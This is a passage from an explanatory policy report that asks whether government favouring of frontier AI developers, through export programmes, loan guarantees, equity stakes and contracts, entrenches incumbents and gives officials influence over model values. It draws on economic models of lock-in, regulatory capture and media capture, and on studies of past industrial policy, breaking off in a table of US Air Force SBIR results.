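# Government selection of AI firms: does it lock in incumbents and shape model values?

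## What it means for a government to select AI firms, and what is feared

A government selects AI firms when it gives named developers an advantage that comparable rivals do not get, or when it shuts named developers out. This is part of industrial policy, which is government action intended to change which industries or firms grow. Most of the current argument concerns frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable general-purpose models. A "national champion" is a firm that a government favours because it expects the firm to serve national economic or strategic aims.

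Critics of government selection of AI firms make two claims. The lock-in claim is that when a state favors a few developers, they become so hard to displace that even a better or cheaper rival cannot win their customers at reasonable cost. The influence claim is that this preference gives governments influence over model values, meaning the stable tendencies in a model's statements, refusals, factual assumptions and priorities. People often conflate the two claims, but either could be true without the other. A government could entrench a firm without ever caring how its chatbot answers questions about elections, or it could influence the output of a firm that loses its market two years later.

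### Forms of selection

The lightest form of selection is official designation, in which a government puts a firm on an approved list and vouches for it. In the US Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), for example, officials offer to present chosen packages of AI hardware, models and applications to foreign buyers, and to prioritise the firms' export licence applications. Government contracts matter more to most firms because they bring revenue. A government can buy from one developer and not another, or sign an offtake agreement, which commits it to buy a firm's output for a set period.

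Governments also lend to firms or guarantee their loans. A guarantee means taxpayers cover the lender's losses if the firm fails, so the firm can borrow more cheaply. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025 and backed away from the idea after a public outcry, according to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute. Governments can go further and buy shares, which give them a claim on profits and sometimes a say in decisions. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, describes the US government's agreement in August 2025 to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9 per cent stake. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites reports that senior officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about similar stakes.

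Governments can also favour a firm by giving it access to land and computing power, which are scarce. The US Department of Energy has picked four of its own sites for AI data centres, and a state that owns supercomputers can choose who trains models on them. Faster permits and licences cost the treasury little and can save a firm months. Governments can also exclude firms, as the US Commerce Department does by barring any member controlled by a "country of concern" from its export consortia.

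Some public support is open to any firm that buys the right equipment. Chen counts the full upfront tax write-off for qualifying assets as hidden public spending, along with the exemption of computer equipment from tariffs, which cost an estimated $19 billion in 2025. These measures are industrial policy without selection, although the biggest buyers gain most. Some forms of selection are less exclusive than others. The Department of Commerce set no cap on the number of export packages it may designate, lets rejected applicants try again and grants no antitrust immunity. Firms that aren't selected should worry less about such a program than about an exclusive contract.

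### How a developer sets model values

A developer shapes what a model says at several points, and outside pressure could enter at any of them.

Developers first shape a model's values when they choose its training data. A language model first learns by predicting text in very large collections, and the developer decides which sources to include or remove and how much weight to give each language. A model trained on text with little criticism of a government has little such criticism to repeat. Changing the data usually means an expensive new training run, and outsiders can rarely inspect it.

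In the next stage, post-training, people or other models write sample answers and compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. Much of a model's tone and many of its refusals come from this stage. To keep the judgements consistent, developers write behaviour specifications, which set out how the model should act when, say, a user asks about a disputed election or a dangerous chemical. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. A government that wanted a lasting change could press for different wording in such a document. Where the developer publishes it, anyone can compare the versions.

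The remaining controls are applied outside the finished model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Output filters are separate programs that check answers and block those that break a rule. A developer can change either within hours without touching the model's parameters, so they are the obvious controls to adjust when an official wants a quick change. They are also the easiest to undo. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, a user can leave out the developer's prompt and filters. The effects of data and post-training remain in the parameters until someone removes them through further training.

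Model values differ from usage restrictions, the limits a developer puts on what customers may do. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out over the company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. The dispute was not about the opinions Anthropic's models express. But a developer can also train its model to refuse a forbidden use. The restriction is then part of the model's values, and a government that wants it removed has to ask for a different model.

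### What each claim needs

The lock-in claim requires three things to be true in sequence.

1. *The state gives the firm something it would not otherwise have had.* A loan on ordinary market terms adds little, and so does official blessing for a deal already under way. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the US programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. To the extent that officials do so, the claim fails at the outset. Useful evidence includes the terms of awards and, better, a comparison between chosen firms and applicants who narrowly missed out.
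2. *The advantage improves the firm's position against its rivals.* It might lower the firm's costs, pay for a stronger model or bring in customers whom others lose. Market shares, prices and borrowing costs before and after selection bear on this, again with the near-misses for comparison.
3. *The position outlasts the help and withstands a better or cheaper rival.* A large market share does not establish this, because a firm may lead on merit. The telling cases are customers who stay with a worse product because moving costs too much, and capable firms that cannot get into a government programme at all. Frequent changes among the leaders would count against lock-in.

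The influence claim has a longer chain.

1. *The government has leverage.* It controls something the firm needs and cannot easily replace, such as a licence or a large part of its revenue. Accounts, contracts and pending applications can show how much the firm stands to lose.
2. *Officials use that leverage to seek a change in content, or the firm expects them to and moves first.* Contract clauses, letters and court records document open pressure. Anticipation leaves few traces, so a lack of documents is weak evidence that nothing happened.
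3. *The developer changes its data, post-training, specification, prompts or filters.* Successive versions of a published specification help here, as do accounts from staff.
4. *The model that the public uses answers differently.* Researchers can put the same questions to versions from before and after the pressure. If the developer builds a special version for one ministry and leaves the public model alone, the state has shaped its own tool and not what citizens read.

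Tests of models provide direct evidence only about the last of these. A model may favour its government's account of events because its training text does, without any official having asked for it.

### The comparison that matters

Both claims are about what selection adds, so the right comparison is with the market concentration and state influence that would exist without it, both of which would be substantial.

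The AI industry tends toward concentration even without government selection. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, Sitaraman and Pascal observe that the makers of essential AI hardware are monopolies or close to it, and that only a few companies in the world can pay for cloud infrastructure at scale. Training a model also takes enormous amounts of this expensive computing power. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, adds that those companies lock customers into their existing products and can absorb losses that would put a smaller firm out of business.

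Private money is also plentiful, at least in the United States. Five large technology companies put about $342 billion into AI and data centres in 2025, according to a figure Chen cites, and Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners, involves no public funds. Chen concludes that the Trump administration's help does less to start investment than to sustain it by making returns more certain. If so, the amount a government spends may be a poor guide to the effect of selection, since a guarantee that never pays out could matter more than a grant. Selection can also reduce concentration if a government backs a challenger or spreads its contracts among several firms.

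A government can also influence firms without picking favourites. According to R Street Institute, Brendan Carr, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war, which did not require owning shares in them. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department lifted export limits on the two Anthropic models in June 2026 after a review of national security concerns. That episode concerned security, not opinions, but the department's power over the company did not depend on a subsidy or a stake. In China, according to The Cairo Review, officials steer private AI labs through cybersecurity reviews and model registration as well as through purchasing and the allocation of computing power. Rules such as registration can apply whether or not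 the government favours a firm.

If a favoured firm's model reflects its government's views, the favour explains this only to the extent that models from comparable, unfavoured firms in the same country reflect those views less.

### Who holds which view

People who disagree on most other things object to government selection of AI firms. R Street Institute argues that if the state part-owns AI companies, officials must decide which firms deserve support and which uses are acceptable, and they end up "picking winners and losers". To link selection to lock-in, it cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission answerable for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies, because it relies on them to deliver. Kahn later concluded that the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, was so captive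 to the airlines that only abolishing it would help consumers.

R Street also argues that every government stake gives officials another point at which to press on what a model may say. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE, warns that even a government-backed oligopoly could distort the production of knowledge. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, has warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that is already under way. R Street's best evidence is the administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This shows that officials can use a stake to override a business decision. It is an extrapolation to say they would use one to change a chatbot's answers, though not a far-fetched one given Carr's conduct. R Street opposes government ownership and profit-sharing but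 accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

Other critics object to champions that escape competition rules, not to state power itself. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of a race with China wins AI firms patronage, lets them portray regulation as harmful to the nation and makes them "too strategically important, to fail". It says opponents of a federal data-protection law and of a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 used the race to argue against them. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) likewise blames weak antitrust enforcement and the movement of AI investors into government. On this view, a state can entrench a firm simply by not enforcing the law against it, which evidence about subsidies alone would not show.

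Sitaraman and Pascal criticize "unregulated national champions", by which they mean firms that still obey tax and workplace law but face no regulation of market structure, such as a rule that a cloud provider must serve all customers on equal terms or may not also develop models. They expect these firms to innovate less and charge more without competition or such rules. They also fear that firms will gain influence over the government, the reverse of R Street's fear. A government with a single supplier has to accept that supplier's terms, and the firm's leaders might withhold a critical service over a political disagreement. Their example is Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine.

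Sitaraman and Pascal propose publicly owned computing power, data and models alongside a private industry under utility-style rules. R Street would regard much of that as the problem. Chen is closer to Sitaraman and Pascal, and wants to redirect state power towards workers and the public instead of withdrawing it. Part of the disagreement is about whether developers depend on the government or the government depends on them, which can be checked case by case. Either one is exposed to pressure if it cannot replace the other.

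The case for concentrated backing begins with rivalry with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to three ideas that spread among US officials: that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human mental work) was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who accepts all three will think the lead is worth some lost competition at home. The argument weakens a good deal if a lead is brief or easy to copy, because then a country needs a steady supply of strong firms more than it needs one early winner. A milder version concerns markets abroad. The Department of Commerce (2026) ties continued American leadership to exporting AI to allies. The presidential order behind its programme, which CyberScoop quotes, seeks worldwide adoption of American "standards, and governance models"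 as well as technology, so some supporters of selection openly want influence over how AI behaves abroad.

A single national effort also looks attractive if the next models will cost more than private firms can raise, or if rival firms would waste scarce chips duplicating one another's work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has taken this argument furthest. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), he proposes that the US government bar private companies from working on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock contrast this with the view of Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, who wants to avoid closed and centralised development and to favour technologies that help defenders. They would not commit to either approach yet. They want governments to spend heavily on expertise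 and information first, partly because regulatory arrangements are hard to reverse.

Of the arguments for government involvement, security depends least on forecasts about AI. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, points out in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that Silicon Valley has little background in counterespionage, while its competitor is a state. Laye draws on a workshop of six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. They saw that gap but doubted that Washington could run a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, because the talent is in private firms. Laye instead proposes copying the US Covid vaccine programme, with the government setting targets, coordinating computing power and protecting the labs from spies. The government would also fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, so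 its support would not be limited to incumbents.

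## What economic theory predicts about entrenchment and control of content

Government help for a firm can end with the next budget, so the lock-in claim depends on the firm's advantage lasting after the help ends. Economists have described three mechanisms that could make this happen in AI. Cheap finance can let a favoured firm outlast its rivals, early customers can help it make a better product than theirs, and the firm can use its new power to lobby for more protection. In other theories, support brings more competitors into a market. There is less theory on the influence claim, and most of it concerns newspapers and television.

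### Cheaper capital

In a hypothetical case, two equally good developers each borrow $20 billion for equipment. The government guarantees one firm's debt, so that firm pays 5 per cent interest, or $1.0 billion a year. Its rival pays 9 per cent, or $1.8 billion. In an ordinary year, each firm earns an operating profit (profit before interest) of $3 billion, so both make money after interest. Then a price war cuts each firm's operating profit to $1.5 billion. The backed firm still makes a profit of $0.5 billion after interest, while its rival loses $0.3 billion even though its product is as good as before.

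The backed firm breaks even at an operating profit of $1.0 billion and the rival at $1.8 billion, so at operating profits between those figures, only the backed firm makes money. This gives the backed firm a reason to start the price war itself. It gives up $1.5 billion a year during the war, but it can gain the rival's customers if the rival quits.

Whether the rival quits depends on its investors. A loss of $0.3 billion a year is small next to $20 billion of equipment, and owners who expect the losses to be temporary could cover them for a long time. A rival that belongs to a cash-rich technology company may not need to borrow at all. Even if the rival went bankrupt, its data centres would still be usable. If a new owner bought the equipment for $10 billion and borrowed at the same 9 per cent, it would pay $0.9 billion a year, less than the backed firm pays. Cheap capital therefore keeps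 competitors out of a market only if every later challenger faces the same disadvantage, or if the backed firm gains a lasting advantage while competing with the rival, such as customers who stay with it afterwards.

Borrowing gaps of this size do occur. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) calculate that private Chinese manufacturers paid an effective interest rate almost double that of state-owned ones between 1998 and 2007. Their figures do not show how much of the gap was due to official favour and how much to ordinary differences in risk.

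### Learning and scale

Some products become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. An AI developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more sales and learn from more failures, and outside programmers have more reason to write software for its models. W. Brian Arthur worked out how increasing returns affect a market in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and in the published article that followed, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

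In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each customer values their favourite at 100 and the alternative at 85, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value for everyone who comes later. At first, people pick their favourites. But once A is eight customers ahead, its lead is worth 16 points, which outweighs the 15-point preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on. If each adoption keeps adding value like this, one technology will almost certainly take the whole market eventually, but nobody can tell beforehand which one.

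If a government orders A for four of its offices before anyone else has chosen, A starts halfway to its threshold. Its lead is then equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival, and the standard formula for such a walk gives A a 75 per cent chance of reaching +8 before −8, compared with 50 per cent without the order. An order for eight offices would lock the market in to A, even if the government never bought again.

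This result closely fits the definition of lock-in. When A is 50 customers ahead, B would have to improve by more than 85 points to win even the people who like it best. A small subsidy for B at that stage has no effect, and Arthur warns that a large one may drive out A instead. A government with a clear favourite does best to intervene at the outset. At that point, however, it may not know which technology it should favour, because nobody has yet seen how good either could become.

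Several of Arthur's assumptions fit AI badly. The technologies in his model have no owners, so nobody sets their prices, whereas a well-funded AI challenger can win early customers by selling below cost. His customers choose only once, but a business that rents an AI model by the month can switch. Arthur also points out that two technologies can share a market if the gains from learning run out. In the example, if only the first five adopters added value, no lead could be worth more than 10 points, and people who preferred B by 15 points would keep buying it.

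The theory's prediction therefore depends on how long the gains from size continue. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe fierce competition among the leading developers. They also describe large economies of scale and scope (savings from producing more, and from producing several things together), which may concentrate the market later. If they are right, AI has not yet passed a point like Arthur's threshold, and a modest government order now could matter more than a large one in five years.

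### Lobbying by protected firms

A firm that has won protection can spend part of the proceeds on keeping it. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Import quotas on oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though American refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. Stigler argued that they didn't seek the cash because newcomers to refining would have claimed a share of it.

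An industry with enough political power will therefore try to control entry. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and federal control over deposit insurance, which had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60 per cent.

The public puts up with rules that favor a few firms because the losses are thinly spread. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $10 a year and gives two firms $1 billion each. The country is $1 billion worse off, but the firms will spend a great deal to keep the rule, and nobody will spend a week fighting it to save $10. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries can put more resources into such campaigns. With only a few beneficiaries, it is harder for any one of them to leave the others to pay.

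Two measures that now help AI developers give them little protection from new competitors. Newcomers can claim the tax write-off for equipment as easily as established firms can, and the Department of Commerce currently sets no limit on the number of packages in the US export programme. Stigler's theory predicts that the firms chosen for the programme would eventually ask for a limit, or for conditions that a small company could not afford to meet.

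They would not necessarily get it. Stigler's evidence was mixed. As the theory predicts, American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them and where road haulage threatened railways less. But in his tests on occupational licensing, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, economists soon replaced the strong version of the theory, in which rules serve only the industry, with one in which several interests bargain. They kept the idea that the industry always gets a hearing, while everyone else has to organise first. In AI, some of the firms left out of a programme are very rich and already employ lobbyists.

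Stigler also noted that protected firms lose some control over their own decisions. Politics "automatically admits powerful outsiders to the industry's councils", so a railway, for instance, cannot close an unprofitable line without a political fight. US Steel had a similar experience with its plant in Illinois. The lock-in claim and the influence claim are connected, because a firm that depends on officials for its position has to give them something in return. Stigler had votes and campaign resources in mind, but an AI developer could also offer cooperation over what its model tells people. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites a related argument by the economist Luigi Zingales that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to gain political power, which then protects its market power.

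### How support can add competitors

A loan guarantee can also keep a market contestable if it goes to the newcomer. Suppose that, in the loan example, the established developer already borrows at 5 per cent because it has cash and a long record, while the newcomer pays 9 per cent because lenders cannot judge it. A guarantee for the newcomer removes the $0.8 billion handicap, and the newcomer survives the price war. Whether a guarantee entrenches a firm or keeps the market contestable depends on which firm would have had the money anyway. Support of this kind has more to offer in a country with few willing lenders than in the United States, where the largest developers can already raise enormous sums.

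Another justification is spillovers, the benefits that a firm creates but cannot charge for, such as methods that other companies copy or staff who leave and start businesses. If a research project costs $10 billion, earns the firm $8 billion and gives others $5 billion of benefits, no private firm would undertake it, although the country would come out $3 billion ahead. A subsidy of a little over $2 billion would make it worthwhile for the firm. The infant-industry argument adds that an industry's costs may be high at first and fall with practice, so it may need protection from foreign competitors until it catches up. Neither argument gives a reason to choose a particular firm. Officials who want the research project done, for example, can invite bids for it.

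Aghion and colleagues show how government support can increase competition. In their model, two strong firms can each work in either of two product markets. Without support, they tend to settle in different markets, where each faces only small and less efficient competitors. A tax break for one market, open to both firms, can draw both into that market. Each then earns little unless it gets ahead of the other, so both have more reason to innovate.

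An example with invented numbers shows why. Each strong firm can make a unit for $8, the small competitors need $10, and customers spend $100 in total whatever the price. A strong firm facing only the small competitors charges just under $10, sells ten units and earns a profit of about $20. If it cuts its costs to $6 a unit, its profit rises to about $40, so the discovery is worth about $20. If both strong firms compete in the same market, they bid the price down to $8 and earn no profit. If one of them then cuts its costs to $6, it can sell 12.5 units at just under $8 and earn about $25, so competition has raised the reward for the discovery from about $20 to about $25.

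That gain disappears if the two firms collude. They would then hold the price near $10 and make $10 each without innovating, so the discovery would add only $15. Support therefore works only if the firms actually compete. A tax break for only one firm does not work either, because it leaves the two firms in separate markets. Aghion and colleagues find some evidence for the theory in their data on Chinese manufacturers.

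Frontier AI developers already sell general-purpose models to much the same customers, so drawing them into the same market would achieve less than it does in the economic model. The warning about aid to a single firm still applies. A government that cares about innovation has a reason to back four developers rather than one, even if they duplicate some work.

### Rebidding and second suppliers

A government can also limit lock-in through how it buys, most simply by ending each contract on a fixed date and inviting new bids. But the first winner has an advantage because it has learned on the job. Suppose two suppliers can each do the work for $100 million, and experience cuts the winner's cost to $70 million for the second contract. The loser's cost is still $100 million, so the winner can bid $99 million, win again and keep nearly all of the saving.

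The government could instead split the first contract. Each supplier would learn less, so suppose both suppliers' costs fall only to $85 million. Because they are evenly matched, the second contract would go for about $85 million, $14 million less than before. Splitting saves money if setting up two suppliers costs less than that $14 million. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions*, a theoretical study of this kind of purchasing, also finds that dividing orders lowers the total expected cost only in some cases.

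Most of this theory comes from studies of weapons buying. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, analyse a contract in which the developer of a weapon makes the first batch and then has to bid against a second manufacturer for the rest. Two suppliers who expect to share the work may stop trying to undercut each other. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* notes that theorists expect strong incentives to collude unless the bidders are unsure of each other's costs. That uncertainty is likely with sophisticated technology in the early phases of production, a description that fits AI better than most of what governments buy.

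A second arms maker can build the same missile from the first maker's drawings, but a second AI supplier has to offer a different model, because no developer will hand its best model to a competitor. The government can therefore credibly threaten to switch only if it keeps its data, instructions and software in a form that works with either model.

### What it costs to silence the press

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) presents a four-step model of how a government that cannot censor the press can still keep bad news out of it.

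1. The politician in office is either good or bad. If the politician is bad, there is some chance that the media find proof, and every outlet then has it. Outlets cannot invent stories.
2. The politician privately offers each outlet something in return for silence. This can be cash, or a policy that helps another of the owner's businesses.
3. Each outlet accepts or publishes. The outlets that publish divide an audience worth a fixed amount, *a*.
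4. Voters read what appears and then vote. A single report is enough to inform them all.

To suppress a story, the politician must offer every outlet the full amount *a*, not just what it would have earned from its share of the audience. If all the others have agreed to keep quiet, an outlet that refuses becomes the only one with the story and collects all of *a*. Paying off most of the outlets is useless, since one report is enough to make the story public.

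A politician may also have to spend more than a dollar to deliver a dollar's worth of benefit, because direct payments may be illegal or risk a scandal. Besley and Prat call the amount spent per dollar of benefit τ. Silencing all *n* outlets costs *n* × τ × *a*, and the politician pays if that is no more than *r*, the value of staying in office.

Suppose the audience is worth $10 million, giving an outlet $1 of benefit costs the politician $2, and staying in office is worth $200 million to the politician. Each outlet's silence then costs $20 million. The politician would pay $60 million to silence three outlets but not $400 million to silence 20, so with 20 the story appears. The politician would pay to silence at most ten outlets. If each outlet asked only for its ordinary share of the audience's value, the total would be $20 million for any number of outlets, and having more of them would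 not make the story more likely to appear.

Besley and Prat also consider officials who can offer only access, such as an exclusive interview. Having more outlets makes capture harder here too, because an interview that every outlet gets is worth little to each. High entry costs make capture more likely by keeping the number of outlets down. Ownership also affects capture, through τ. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers, so a government could please the carmaker with import limits or new roads without paying a newspaper.

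Some loose evidence supports the model. The intelligence chief of Peru under Alberto Fujimori kept records of his bribes, which were about a hundred times larger for the media than for judges and politicians. Across 88 countries, heads of government had been in office an average of 10.8 years where newspaper ownership was concentrated and 5.3 years where it was not. Besley and Prat call this comparison crude and do not interpret it as causal, since a long-serving ruler may well be the reason a country has few newspapers.

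Under the model, selection could make AI content easier to control in two ways. If selection entrenches a few developers, *n* falls. Selection also lowers τ, because a government that already lends to a firm, buys from it and licenses its exports has many lawful ways to reward it. As a rough guide to *n*, Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration for the use of frontier models at about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine firms of equal size.

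### When a selected firm complies

Besley and Prat's politician hands out rewards. A government that has already selected a firm can threaten to take something away, and the firm's choice comes down to a simple comparison. It complies when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *V* is the value of its privileges, *p* is the added probability of losing them if it refuses, and *C* is the cost of complying. That cost includes the customers and staff who leave, the engineering work, and any further demands that giving in may invite.

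The developer in the earlier example saves $0.8 billion a year through its guaranteed loan, so renewing the guarantee for five years is worth $4 billion to it, without discounting later savings. Officials signal that they dislike how the firm's model answers questions about a war. The firm expects that changing the answers would cost it $600 million in lost customers and $200 million to replace staff who resign, or $800 million in total. It complies if it thinks refusing would raise the risk of losing the guarantee by more than 20 percentage points, because the expected loss from refusing would then exceed $800 million. For example, the expected loss is $1 billion if the added risk is 25 points, but only $600 million if it is 15 points.

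If lock-in leaves customers with no alternative, compliance might cost the firm only $100 million in lost business. *C* then falls to $300 million, and any added risk above 7.5 points is enough to make the firm comply. Entrenchment can thus make a firm more willing to comply even when the government's threats are no stronger.

Officials cannot credibly threaten to withdraw a guarantee during a term in which they have no right to do so. Long, fixed terms therefore protect a model's content better than annual renewals do, but they also entrench the firm for longer.

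Governments can increase what a developer stands to lose by combining their threats. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger trace a powerful state's influence abroad to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. Their targets are foreign, but the logic would apply at home wherever the law lets officials link separate matters. If the developer also had an export licence and a contract worth $2 billion each, and could lose everything together, *V* would be $8 billion. Any added risk above 10 percentage points would then outweigh the original $800 million cost of complying.

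*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by the same economists, explains that a state gains from the gap between what an action costs the firm and what it is worth to the state. Small changes to a chatbot's answers could create such a gap. Few customers will leave over a softened paragraph about a minister, but the minister may value it highly. The firm takes account of the harm to misinformed readers only to the extent that they notice and leave.

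### Where AI differs from the press

The most serious gap in the comparison is that a government may not need to persuade anyone. A law or registration rule can bind every developer at once, and it is about as hard to pass with three developers as with 20. Besley and Prat recognise that censorship and libel law affect how often outlets have proof they can print, but in their model these laws do not change what a government must offer outlets to keep quiet. Having many developers helps protect against bargains and favours, but against legislation people have to rely on courts and constitutions, or on copies of open-weight models they have already downloaded.

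A government may also be able to pressure a supplier that all the developers share, such as the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Akimitsu argues that the danger of depending on such a supplier is losing the supply, since a higher price would barely change the cost of the finished product. Officials who control access to advanced chips could threaten nine developers almost as easily as one.

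In the media model, one honest newspaper informs every voter, so a politician gains nothing by silencing three outlets out of 20. But someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only that chatbot's answer. If three developers out of 20 have three-quarters of the users, a deal with those three reaches three-quarters of the users, whatever the other 17 do. The number of developers then matters less than how users are divided among them. Developers may also gain less by refusing a deal than newspapers do. A newspaper with an exclusive story sells more copies, but people who chose a model to write software may never learn that it also gives more candid answers about politics.

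On the other hand, it is harder to suppress a fact in a model than in a newspaper. An editor can drop one story, but a model answers millions of different questions, and the fact may come out in a translation, a history essay or a piece of code. Crudely blocking a topic causes odd refusals on other topics, and researchers can ask the same question a thousand times and publish the results. This makes it harder and riskier for a firm to comply with officials' demands, mostly when the changes are conspicuous. A slight shift in emphasis across many answers is easier to make and harder to prove.

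A model's answers can be slanted without government influence. Besley and Prat cite theories in which newspapers lean towards what readers already believe, or reporters bring their own ideology. In some of these theories, more outlets mean more bias. A developer that wants to please its users could similarly slant its model towards what they already believe.

Finally, Besley and Prat assume the politician has all the bargaining power, but a large AI developer may have a good deal of its own. A ministry that relies on one company's model would hurt itself by cancelling the contract, so the company can dismiss a threat to do so. Adding a second supplier weakens the company's position. Suppose a sole supplier has a $4 billion contract, complying with an official demand would cost it $800 million, and refusing would add only 10 percentage points to the risk of losing the contract. The expected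 loss from refusing is $400 million, so the firm refuses. If the work is split between two firms, each contract is worth $2 billion, but the ministry can easily do without either firm, and the added risk rises to 50 points. The expected loss is then $1 billion, so a firm facing the same $800 million cost complies. A government that brings in a second supplier to prevent lock-in therefore gains leverage over both, unless the contracts limit its grounds for switching to matters such as price and performance.

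## Statistical studies of past industrial policy

Governments rarely pick firms at random, so the effects of their choices are hard to judge. Suppose officials give awards to the ten fastest-growing of a hundred young developers. Without any help, those ten would have grown by 40 per cent the next year and the other ninety by 10 per cent. Even if the award does nothing, anyone who simply compares the two groups will attribute 30 percentage points of growth to it. Economists call this selection bias. It also makes lock-in harder to establish, since a chosen firm may lead its market on merit.

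The bias can also run the other way. When officials prop up struggling firms, a subsidy that helped can look as if it did harm. A convincing study therefore needs a reason why one firm got help and a similar firm didn't that is unrelated to how good either firm was. Economists have found such reasons in the cut-off scores of competitions, in military geography and in close elections.

### Spreading support across an industry

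Aghion and colleagues tested whether support raises productivity more when many firms in an industry share it than when a few take most of it. In their theory, support works by making strong firms compete, so it should be more effective when shared widely. They used official records of all medium and large manufacturers in China from 1998 to 2007, excluding firms with foreign owners or majority state ownership, which left more than a million yearly observations. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs.

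For each industry in each city, the economists scored how widely officials had spread the support. The score is 0 if one firm receives everything, 0.5 if two firms share the money equally, and 0.9 if ten do. Productive firms may attract large subsidies, so the economists left each firm's own support out of the score used for that firm. They also compared each firm with itself in other years.

Moving from a score of 0 to a score of 1 was associated with productivity that was 3 to 4 per cent higher for subsidies, 6 to 8 per cent higher for cheap loans and 9 to 10 per cent higher for tax holidays. Few real policy changes are that large; going from two equal recipients of subsidies to ten would mean a gain of about 1.5 per cent. The age of the recipients mattered more. When the economists gave extra weight to support for young firms, the estimate for subsidies roughly tripled, while giving extra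 weight to large firms did not raise it.

The evidence was weaker for their other prediction, that support works better in industries that are already competitive. The estimate for subsidies was indistinguishable from zero, and tariffs aimed at competitive industries were associated with lower productivity. Firms that borrowed at below-average rates were, if anything, about 1 per cent less productive, which does not support the case for loan guarantees. Chinese officials had not directed subsidies towards competitive industries either. Across cities, there was almost no relation between how competitive an industry was and how much subsidy it received.

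Leaving out a firm's own subsidy doesn't remove every source of bias. A new mayor might spread subsidies more evenly and also cut red tape, and productivity would then rise because there was less red tape. Aghion and colleagues also suggest that firms will lobby less for aid they have to share, which fits Stigler's account of protected industries, but they do not test this suggestion.

The main difficulty in applying these results to AI is scale. China's domestic market was large enough for many manufacturers in most industries to reach an efficient size. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that in a smaller economy, a government may have to choose between more rivals and lower costs, and they suggest exposing the supported firms to foreign competition instead. Frontier AI presents a similar trade-off even in the United States, because each developer has to pay for its own enormous training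 runs. The results give some support to the earlier argument for backing several developers, and stronger support to including young firms among them, but they do not show how many frontier developers a country should have.

### Narrow competitions and repeat winners

The US Air Force provides a cleaner comparison, because it ran two kinds of competition at the same time and recorded the losing applicants' scores. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which federal agencies pay small firms for research. In a conventional SBIR competition, officials specify what they want, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018, the Air Force also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might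 need. Officials hoped to bring in new suppliers after mergers had left the defence industry with fewer large contractors.

Both used the same selection process. Evaluators scored each proposal independently, and awards went to the highest-ranked proposals until the money ran out. Firms that narrowly won are much like firms that narrowly lost, so a later difference between them is probably the effect of the award. Comparing firms in this way is called a regression discontinuity design. The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023.

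Their estimates of the effect of winning, in percentage points, are as follows.

| What happened to the firm later | Conventional award | Open award | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | −8.6 | +11.4 | 16.6% |
| Venture capital investment | −0.6 | +11.8 | 9.2% |
| Patent | −8.7 | +8.9 | 11.2% |
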